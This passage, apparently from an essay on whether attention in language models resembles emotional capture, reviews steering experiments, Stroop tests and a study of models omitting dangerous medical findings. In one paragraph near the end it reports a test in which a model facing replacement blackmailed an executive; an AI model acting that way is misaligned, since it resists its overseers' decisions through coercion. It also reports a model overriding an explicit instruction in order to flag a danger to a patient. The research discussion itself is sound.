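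They then set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how much less the running vector pointed in the emotion's direction. The heads whose removal caused the largest drop became their candidates. On a new set of events, removing the top few candidates in each layer sharply reduced the emotion measure, and removing more had a diminishing effect. Removing random heads made little difference. To strengthen the candidates, they left out the instruction about emotion and added to each head's output the pattern it typically produced for an emotion such as anger. Strengthening only a few heads per layer raised the measure steeply.

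These tests measured a direction inside the model, not what it wrote. To change the writing, the researchers strengthened selected heads together with selected neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The model was given no instruction about emotion, but GPT-4o-mini judged that 99.65% of its replies had the intended emotional tone. The researchers checked these judgements by hand. When they instead added the emotion's direction straight to the running vector, 91% of the replies had the intended tone. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the heads, because the researchers changed the neurons at the same time.

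The evidence from a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, is weaker. Removing the top candidate head in each layer lowered the measure for anger by 119, less than the 129 from removing a random head in each layer. Strengthening was more specific to the candidates, raising the measure by 42 for the top ones and by about 1 for random heads. When the researchers strengthened heads and neurons together at double strength, 66% of all replies had the intended tone, but only 18% of those meant to sound angry did.

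Wang and colleagues changed the outputs of heads, not their attention weights. Setting an output to zero removes everything the head would have passed on, so the result does not show which tokens the head weighted most heavily. The task also separated emotional tone from anything that could justify the emotion. In one example, the model had to reply angrily, as an actor could, to news that a brainstorming session had gone well. Frijda's theory starts with the appraisal of an event as good or bad for a concern, but here the instruction or the researchers' added signal replaced that appraisal.

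### What an intervention can establish

The test with two conflicting facts is good evidence that attention weights can change a model's priorities. The prompt contained both facts, and raising the weights on one was enough to make the answer follow it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes steering similarly, as a contest between the rules in an instruction and the rules a model derives from the rest of the context, where attention determines which rules dominate. Anything that could control the weights could therefore give the smoke priority over the commas. This supports the modest claim that softmax attention could help carry out capture.

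Steering a model doesn't show whether an unsteered model ever changes its priorities this way. Multiplying some weights by 100 in dozens of heads at once may create a state that no ordinary text would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's altered attention weights.

Steering also cannot show that anything captured the model's attention, because the experimenter chose what should have priority. Electrical stimulation of the brain has the same limitation. A surgeon who passes a current through the frontal eye field, a region that helps control gaze, can make a patient's eyes turn to one side. This shows that the region can direct gaze, but not that the patient cared about anything on that side. If the patient's eyes happen to land on a spider, fear may follow and keep them there, in which case the patient's own concern would explain why they kept looking,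 even though the current caused the first look.

### An engineer, a danger list and a concern

Suppose a model is counting the ingredients in the recipe with the smoke line, and something adds to the scores of certain tokens:

$$s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+c_t\,r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is how strongly token $j$ bears on a danger, and $c_t$ is how much that danger counts at time $t$. If $r_j$ is 1 for "smoke" and 0 for the other tokens, and $c_t$ is 3, then the weight of "smoke" in the four-token example rises from 0.61 to 0.97. Suppose this happens in enough heads for the model to stop counting and warn the user. The extra term could have three different origins:

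1. An engineer reads the recipe, notices the smoke line and raises its scores by hand.
2. A fixed rule raises the score of any word on a list of dangers, always by the same amount.
3. An internal state tracks the system's own concern for the user's safety. It raises the scores of whatever bears on the smoke, and keeps them raised until the user reports that everyone is out of the building.

The theories of emotion would judge these cases differently.

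| Theory | Engineer | Danger list | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | No, since the engineer does the monitoring | An interruption, but not for a need of the system's own | Yes |
| Oatley and Johnson-Laird | No | No, since the system has no priority of its own to pursue | Yes, if the whole system changes mode |
| Frijda | No concern | No concern | Yes, if the system becomes ready to act and that aim has control precedence |
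| Sloman | No motive | No motive | Only if the smoke tends to return after the system has decided to postpone it |
| De Sousa | No | No, since the rule only highlights words | Yes, if it also changes which questions the system pursues and what it concludes |
| Brady | No appraisal | A crude appraisal at best, with nothing to check it | Yes, if the system goes on to examine the danger |
| James | No | No | No, without feelings of bodily change |

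The engineer's case is the clearest. The engineer could just as easily have increased the model's attention to "flour", and the model would have broken off to talk about flour. If the engineer and the model count as one system, that system has a concern, but the concern is the engineer's.

The danger list is harder to dismiss, because evolution may have given animals something similar. An animal may startle at a sudden shadow before it knows what cast it. Beaudoin and colleagues also expect the estimate of a motive's insistence to be rough, and a word list is rough. It would match "smoked paprika" and miss "I can't feel my legs". But the animal's response protects something the animal needs, whereas the list would work equally well in a system with no needs. If the list is part of the system and makes it lose count, psychologists could reasonably call this attentional capture, though Frijda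 would still not call it emotional.

Engineers have already built systems like this. Zhong, Wang and Miao (2018), in *An Affect-Rich Neural Conversational Model with Biased Attention and Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, added an emotional term to the attention scores of a chatbot. The chatbot was a recurrent network, not a transformer, but it put the scores through a softmax in the same way. The term came from a list of 13,915 words that people had rated for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. Leaving out some adjustments, the increase for a word is

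$$\eta=\gamma\left[(V-5)^2+(A-3)^2+(D-5)^2\right]$$

where $V$, $A$ and $D$ are the word's ratings and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. A neutral word gets nothing, and "nice", with ratings of 6.95, 3.53 and 6.47, gets $6.2\gamma$. The full version also learns to adjust for a preceding "not" or "very". People preferred this chatbot's replies to those of a comparable system, but it had also learned to favour emotional words in its output, so the preference does not show what the attention term contributed.

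*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) applies a fixed rule to what a car sees. In 50 simulated lane changes, a separate program found the vehicle ahead, and the researchers raised the attention scores of the image tokens that showed it. Adding 4 to the scores in the last eight layers moved the planned path by 17 centimetres on average. The path tended to move towards the vehicle, although someone who feared a collision would steer away. The extra weight made the vehicle more prominent but did not supply an aim, which Frijda's readiness for action requires. Prasad and colleagues did not try raising the scores of other parts of the image, so the shift may have come more from the added weight itself than from its being placed on the vehicle.

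Tang and colleagues identified heads that affected emotion recognition, then raised those heads' attention scores for content words that already received more attention from them. In Gemma 3 4B, this improved the score for recognising emotions in long conversations from 52 to 60 out of 100, while steering random heads in the same layers lowered it to 46. Combining the method with PASTA brought it to 65. The model's existing attention determined which words were boosted, but the researchers chose the heads, the task and the size of the increase. Their method also had no way to stop boosting a word once its emotional significance had passed.

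An internal state that tracked a concern would have to rise and fall with the system's situation. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), an internal state can make a system feel good or bad only if it is present at the time, comes in degrees and has something that distinguishes positive from negative. In the formula, $c_t$ comes in degrees, but it could be equally high for smoke under the door and for news that the fire is out. To produce fear and not just a sense of importance, the state would also need a positive or negative sign that affected what the system did next.

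Proposals for state-dependent signals often borrow from brain chemistry. *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests studying signals modelled on norepinephrine, which can make the brain more sensitive to salient or unexpected inputs. *ZenBrain* (2026) describes an AI memory system with artificial counterparts of four such chemicals, one of which sets an "attention ratio". The ratio could influence which parts of the context the system keeps, but it does not enter the softmax scores, and no code in the production system uses it. Neither tests a signal that raises attention scores while a concern is unresolved and lowers them afterwards.

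If $c_t$ only raised scores, the system would just have a more elaborate danger list, even if the variable were called "concern." The claim that the concern was the system's own would be stronger if $c_t$ also affected which actions the system chose, what risks it accepted and what it gave up to get the user to safety.

A transformer might also have such a state without anyone adding a term to the formula. Training can shape the queries so that a head gives the smoke line more weight while the danger is unresolved and less once a later message says that everyone is safe.

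At any one moment, the attention weights could be identical whether an engineer, a fixed list of danger words or an internal state had raised them. The weights would differ once the model learned that the fire was out, because a fixed list would keep raising the score of "smoke" by the same amount. A drop in the weight would be evidence against a fixed list, but a habit learned from human writing could also cause it.

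## Whether a language model's behaviour shows capture

Psychologists infer attentional capture from worse performance on a task, and researchers can do the same with a language model. If the line about smoke captured a model's attention while it was counting ingredients, the model should count less accurately. This test measures the behaviour of the whole model, regardless of which attention heads produced it.

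Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They list the abilities a generally intelligent system should have and deliberately leave open how a system produces them. Under attention they include *attentional control*, which means keeping to what current goals require, and *stimulus-driven attention*, which means having one's attention drawn by new stimuli and changes in the environment. A system needs enough stimulus-driven attention to notice the fire and enough attentional control to finish the recipe. Burnell and colleagues add that existing benchmarks cover attention poorly. Their category of stimulus-driven attention is broader than emotional capture, since it would include a model that remarked on any odd line, whether about smoke or carpet.

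In one 2026 study, models could not keep to their task when something irrelevant competed with it. Another study from that year found the opposite failure, with models keeping to their task so closely that they left out a threat to someone's life.

### Reading the word instead of naming the colour

In the original Stroop task, from the 1930s, the words are names of colours. A person who sees "RED" in blue ink has to say "blue", and the habit of reading interferes. Patel, Wang and Fan (2026) gave this task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, using images of word lists of different lengths. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reprints, both models read the words almost perfectly at every length. They also named the colours well when word and ink matched, but when the two conflicted,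 their colour-naming accuracy collapsed as the lists grew.

TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicting lists was 91% with 5 words, 57% with 10, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95%, even in tests that last an hour. According to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, the models' accuracy on conflicting words fell further, to nearly zero, when the lists also included matching words.

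In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 could solve the task perfectly by writing and running a program that measured the colours. Patel, interviewed in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026), compares this to a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. All these models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists. The failure is still worth explaining because it could have at least three causes, only one of which resembles capture.

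Patel reports that the models named colours nearly perfectly when the lists contained strings of X's instead of words, so their errors are unlikely to come simply from trouble seeing colours in a crowded image. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, found a similar result in CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP chose the right ink colour for about 20% of conflicting words, but for about 78% when the letters were scrambled into nonsense.

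Another possibility is that the models stopped following the instruction to name colours. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that instructions lose influence over a long conversation, and without the instruction a model would probably read the words. The strings of X's cannot rule this out, because there is little to report about a blue "XXXX" except its colour. Patel and colleagues also used neutral office words, which are a better test. If the instruction had lost its influence, a model would read out "desk" when shown the word in blue, whereas competition between two colour names would not stop it from answering "blue". Both models did better with neutral words than with conflicting ones, which favours competition between colour names, but the comparison would have to hold for the longest lists to be conclusive.

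Converting the percentages to counts suggests that the instruction does fade. GPT-4o named about 4.6 colours correctly out of 5, 5.7 out of 10, 4.4 out of 20 and 6 out of 40. It got roughly five right however long the list was, as it would if it named colours for the first few words and then switched to reading. One wrong answer could also lead to the next, since a model predicts each answer partly from the answers it has already written. Claude's results need a further explanation, because it got about 15 right out of 20 but only 10 out of 40. It must have missed colours in the longer list that it would have named correctly in a shorter one. An experimenter could correct each wrong answer before the model continued, or use Spotlight to hold the instruction at a fixed share of attention, and see which restored accuracy on the later words.

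The wording of the question also matters. Teker and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL 7B, a small open model from 2024, for the ink colour of single words. It was right for 60% of conflicting words when the question was short, but for only 31% when they told it to ignore the written word. Across other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. They suggest that mentioning the word made the model consider it more. The model scored 97% under one wording, so it can see the colours and set aside the habit of reading. Its failures under other wordings are therefore partly due to how it interprets the request.

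Patel and colleagues favour the remaining cause, habit. Language models have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours. They argue that a transformer can only reduce the influence of reading, whereas people can enforce a rule against reading from the start, and they treat this as a basic limit of transformer attention.

Tests on many more models cast doubt on a fixed limit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, gave 108 models that accept images a Stroop task and two *flanker* tasks, in which the model had to identify a letter or number surrounded by others. Each question offered two answers. The models did clearly worse when there was a conflict, but the best were nearly perfect. The study also used "squared" versions, which add a second conflict. In the Stroop version, the two possible answers are also words in coloured ink, and the model must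 choose the one whose meaning matches the ink of the target. GPT-4o handled the ordinary conflicts but did not handle the squared versions.

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by much the same team, tested 47 models and added realistic pictures, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy fell from 85% without conflict to 57% with it, and in the squared tasks from 63% to 30%. On the ordinary versions of the classic tasks, the largest models did about as well with conflict as without. On the squared ones, small models guessed, while large models scored below chance when there was a conflict. The researchers take this as a sign of real interference rather than a shortcut. But a model using the shortcut of always choosing the answer with the same word as the target would produce the same pattern.

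They conclude that the ability to resolve conflicts emerges with scale and needs no special mechanism. Patel and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. Both sets of results could be right, because it is easier to override the habit of reading once than forty times in a row, and a large model might manage only the easier task.

If the habit of reading did take over, psychologists could reasonably call it attentional capture, since the word is irrelevant to the task and makes performance worse. It would not be emotional capture, because none of the model's goals depend on the word "RED". The word has priority only because of past training, like the colours that had once earned people money in Anderson and colleagues' experiment.

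### The finding that went unreported

A test for emotional capture must include something important. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a second finding that could kill the patient. One such finding was a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and presses on the heart. Shin gave each description to four models with three instructions. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one in about 100% of cases. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of the models mentioned the dangerous finding when told to report only the nodule.

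The danger did not disrupt the task either, since the models completed the requested work-up in 91% of cases. In a second experiment, Shin placed a small yellow star or a faint disc on chest images. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count pairs of ribs, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image. The two Claude models mentioned it in about half of the counting trials.

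Shin compares these results with inattentional blindness in people. In the best-known experiment, people count the passes in a basketball video, and about half fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. In a later study, 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to report a small image of a gorilla that the researchers had added.

An obvious objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people who miss the gorilla are also following instructions. Being told to count passes is what causes their blindness, so the instruction is not a rival explanation of it. Shin is right that an instruction can cause blindness, but this does not show that the models' instructions did. People who miss the gorilla say afterwards that they saw nothing unusual, whereas a radiologist who noticed a collapsed lung but left it out because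 the form had a box only for nodules would have been obedient, not blind. The objection is strongest for the instruction to report only the nodule, because it forbids any mention of the danger. It is weaker for the request for a work-up and the rib count, where the models were free to mention it.

In a further experiment, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. The results suggest that some of the models had left out the dangerous finding for lack of space. With one question, the answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned it. With three, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 88% of cases. The OpenAI models never mentioned it, even in longer answers.

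Shin also gave 24 of the descriptions to three larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the danger in at most 9% of cases under the two narrow instructions. GPT-5 never did, though it often reached its output limit before answering, which left only 9 usable comparisons for the work-up. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 83% to 96% of cases, and introduced one warning as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". When Shin forbade it to mention any other finding or safety concern and told it that doing so would count as failing the task, it still reported the danger in 96% of cases.

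This is the closest any of these models came to emotional capture. The danger took priority although the task did not call for it, and even when the instructions ruled it out. But Opus 4.8 put the warning before its report, and nothing suggests the warning made the rest of its work worse. A conscientious doctor would do the same without feeling alarmed. Shin proposes that developers give different weight to following instructions and to reporting dangers in training. A rule learned that way might work like the danger list an engineer could add to the attention scores, but be better at distinguishing what counts as a danger.

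### Missing a danger or leaving it out

Shin's comparison shows that a model can report the finding when asked for everything, but not what happened inside the model when it reported only the nodule. The finding might have had no influence on the model's work in those cases, which would be much like missing the gorilla. Or the model might have represented the patient as in danger and written nothing about it, which would not be much like that.

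Asking the model afterwards would not settle this. People are asked about the gorilla after it has gone, but the scan description is still in the model's context when the question comes. A model that answers "yes, there is a collapsed lung" may have used that part of the description only when asked. Shin also had a second model check the reports for omissions, and it found all of them. But the second model was also given the original description, so its success shows that the information was available, not that the first model had registered it.

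If the description of the scan comes before the instruction, the causal mask keeps the vectors at "tension pneumothorax" the same whether the instruction covers everything or only the nodule. Any difference in the model's response must then come from what later positions take from those vectors, which researchers can measure.

The emotion patterns that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could serve as one such measure. In one of their prompts, a user who has taken the painkiller Tylenol feels great and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" pattern became more active in the later layers, especially just before the assistant's reply. The user expressed no fear, so the pattern reflected the danger rather than the tone of the message. If a similar pattern appeared just before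 a report that mentioned only the nodule, the model would have registered the danger but left it out. If the pattern appeared only when the model was going to mention the danger, the omission would look more like blindness.

### Emotional distractors

Neither the Stroop lists nor the scans test whether an irrelevant emotional item makes a model worse at something else. The emotional Stroop task, which uses alarming words in coloured ink, would need some changes because a model has no reaction time in the human sense. It does the same sequence of calculations for each token whatever the words mean. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of 13 open models, used a graded measure that could replace reaction time. Each image showed two colour words, and the researchers recorded how much probability the model gave to the correct colour of the second one. If that probability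 fell from 0.95 to 0.85, they could detect the interference even though the model still gave the right answer.

An experimenter could replace the office words in Patel and colleagues' neutral lists with alarming words of the same length and frequency and compare the scores. The dot-probe task is harder to adapt because a model does not turn from one picture to another. The nearest equivalent might be two short passages, one about a fire and one about a carpet, each followed by an unrelated detail such as a telephone number. If the model was better at recalling the number after the fire passage, that passage would have given priority to the text near it.

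The existing evidence on emotional text is less direct. When Reichman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on their questions about emotional and neutral passages, the gap in accuracy fell from 9 points to 3 for excited passages and from 12 to 4 for surprised ones. For angry passages it hardly changed, from 17 points to 16. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain some of these difficulties better than emotion does. The emotion was also in the passage that the model had to read to find the answer, so it was not a distractor. Shaw and colleagues did use irrelevant stories, but neutral stories also caused much of the disturbance.

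### How long an emotion representation lasts

Emotional capture should also outlast the sentence that caused it. Sofroniew and colleagues used a prompt about a couple's anniversary party to test how far emotional context carries. Things had been "really hard" between the couple lately in one version and "really good" in the other, but the description of the party was the same. In the early layers, the difference between the versions nearly vanished once the wording was the same again. In the late layers, it persisted at a low level through the description, and just before the reply the "happy" pattern was much stronger in the good version.

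A similar effect appeared with people in a text. After a sentence saying that one person was calm and another was not, a later "her" reactivated the representation of the relevant person's emotion in the model's later layers. The model had not kept this representation active in between, but retrieved it when the text referred to that person again.

They looked for something more lasting by training a classifier to detect a speaker's emotion at every point in a dialogue, including dialogues where the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. The classifier reached 76% accuracy for hidden emotions and 39% for speakers on a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting state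 exists, the model either encodes it in a way their simple classifier could not detect, or leaves it implicit in the stored keys and values and retrieves it through attention when needed.

Softmax attention would then help the state persist, but unlike grief, the state might depend on a reminder that stays in the context. An experimenter could test this by blocking all attention to the smoke line after the first paragraph of a reply. If the rest of the reply still showed concern, the concern would have spread to later positions. If the concern vanished, the line itself would have been acting as a constant reminder.

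Some of the patterns subside when a matter is settled. When a user asked for ways to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game of chance, the "anger" pattern was active while the model listed the possible harms. It was weaker during the refusal and much weaker during the offer to help with something else. Frijda's theory would predict this decline if the refusal had satisfied a concern. But the pattern would also fade if it only followed the emotion of the current phrase, because an offer of help isn't angry.

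A pattern can affect what the model does without lasting long. In another test, an early version of the model played an assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail 22% of the time, and more often when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern. Because they strengthened it throughout the test, the experiment does not show that the pattern would have persisted on its own.

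### An experiment that would count

The experiment would need a goal that the model demonstrably has, meaning one it protects in varied situations, without a reminder, and even to its own disadvantage. The model's saying that it cares about something is not enough, and neither is an instruction to care. Opus 4.8 came close when it reported the danger to the patient although that meant failing the task. For a model that works through other software, the goal might be finishing a long job. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" pattern become active when their model noticed, midway through a programming job, how much of its token allowance it had used.

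Suppose a model is responsible for backing up a hospital's records, and in earlier tests it gave up other rewards to complete such backups. It learns that the invented word "velk" in a log means the backup is failing and "dorin" means it is running normally. Half of the trials swap the meanings, so that neither word's spelling can explain the result. The model cannot do anything about the backup for the next hour, and it says it will return to it then. Meanwhile, it counts the ingredients in twenty recipes, one of which contains one of the two words as a stray line.

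The stray word has no use in the counting, so Theeuwes's rule is satisfied. The model has also decided to postpone the matter, which makes this a test of Sloman's perturbance. The main comparisons would be these:

| Change | What emotional capture predicts |
|---|---|
| The word means failure, not normal running | More counting errors, or less probability on the right number |
| The failing backup belongs to a character in a story | Little or no extra cost |
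| Later recipes contain neither word | The cost continues for a while |
| A message reports that the backup is safe | The cost shrinks |
| The researcher blocks attention to the word in the heads that gave it extra weight | The cost shrinks, and by more than when the researcher blocks other heads |

Suppose the model counts correctly in 90% of trials after the word for normal running and in 80% after the word for failure. With 400 trials of each kind, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a 10-point gap. If accuracy after the word for failure returned to about 90% once the backup was safe, the drop would depend on the goal and not on the word. The fictional backup would help distinguish the effect of the model's own goal from a general habit of treating any mention of failure as important.

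Only the test with blocked attention bears on softmax attention in particular. If blocking a few heads removed the extra counting errors, those heads would be part of how the backup disrupted the count. If it made no difference, the model might still show emotional capture, but through feed-forward blocks or through vectors that already carried information about the bad news. It would also be useful to strengthen the same heads after the word for normal running. If that also caused errors, the heads could disrupt counting whatever the word meant, and the model's goal would affect only when they did so.

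A model might pass every other part of the experiment and still count perfectly, because it has enough capacity to represent both the failing backup and the recipes. The scarcity argument predicts this result. The recipes should therefore range in difficulty, up to a level where the model makes mistakes even without a stray word. Patel and colleagues likewise found that conflict severely impaired performance only when their lists were long.
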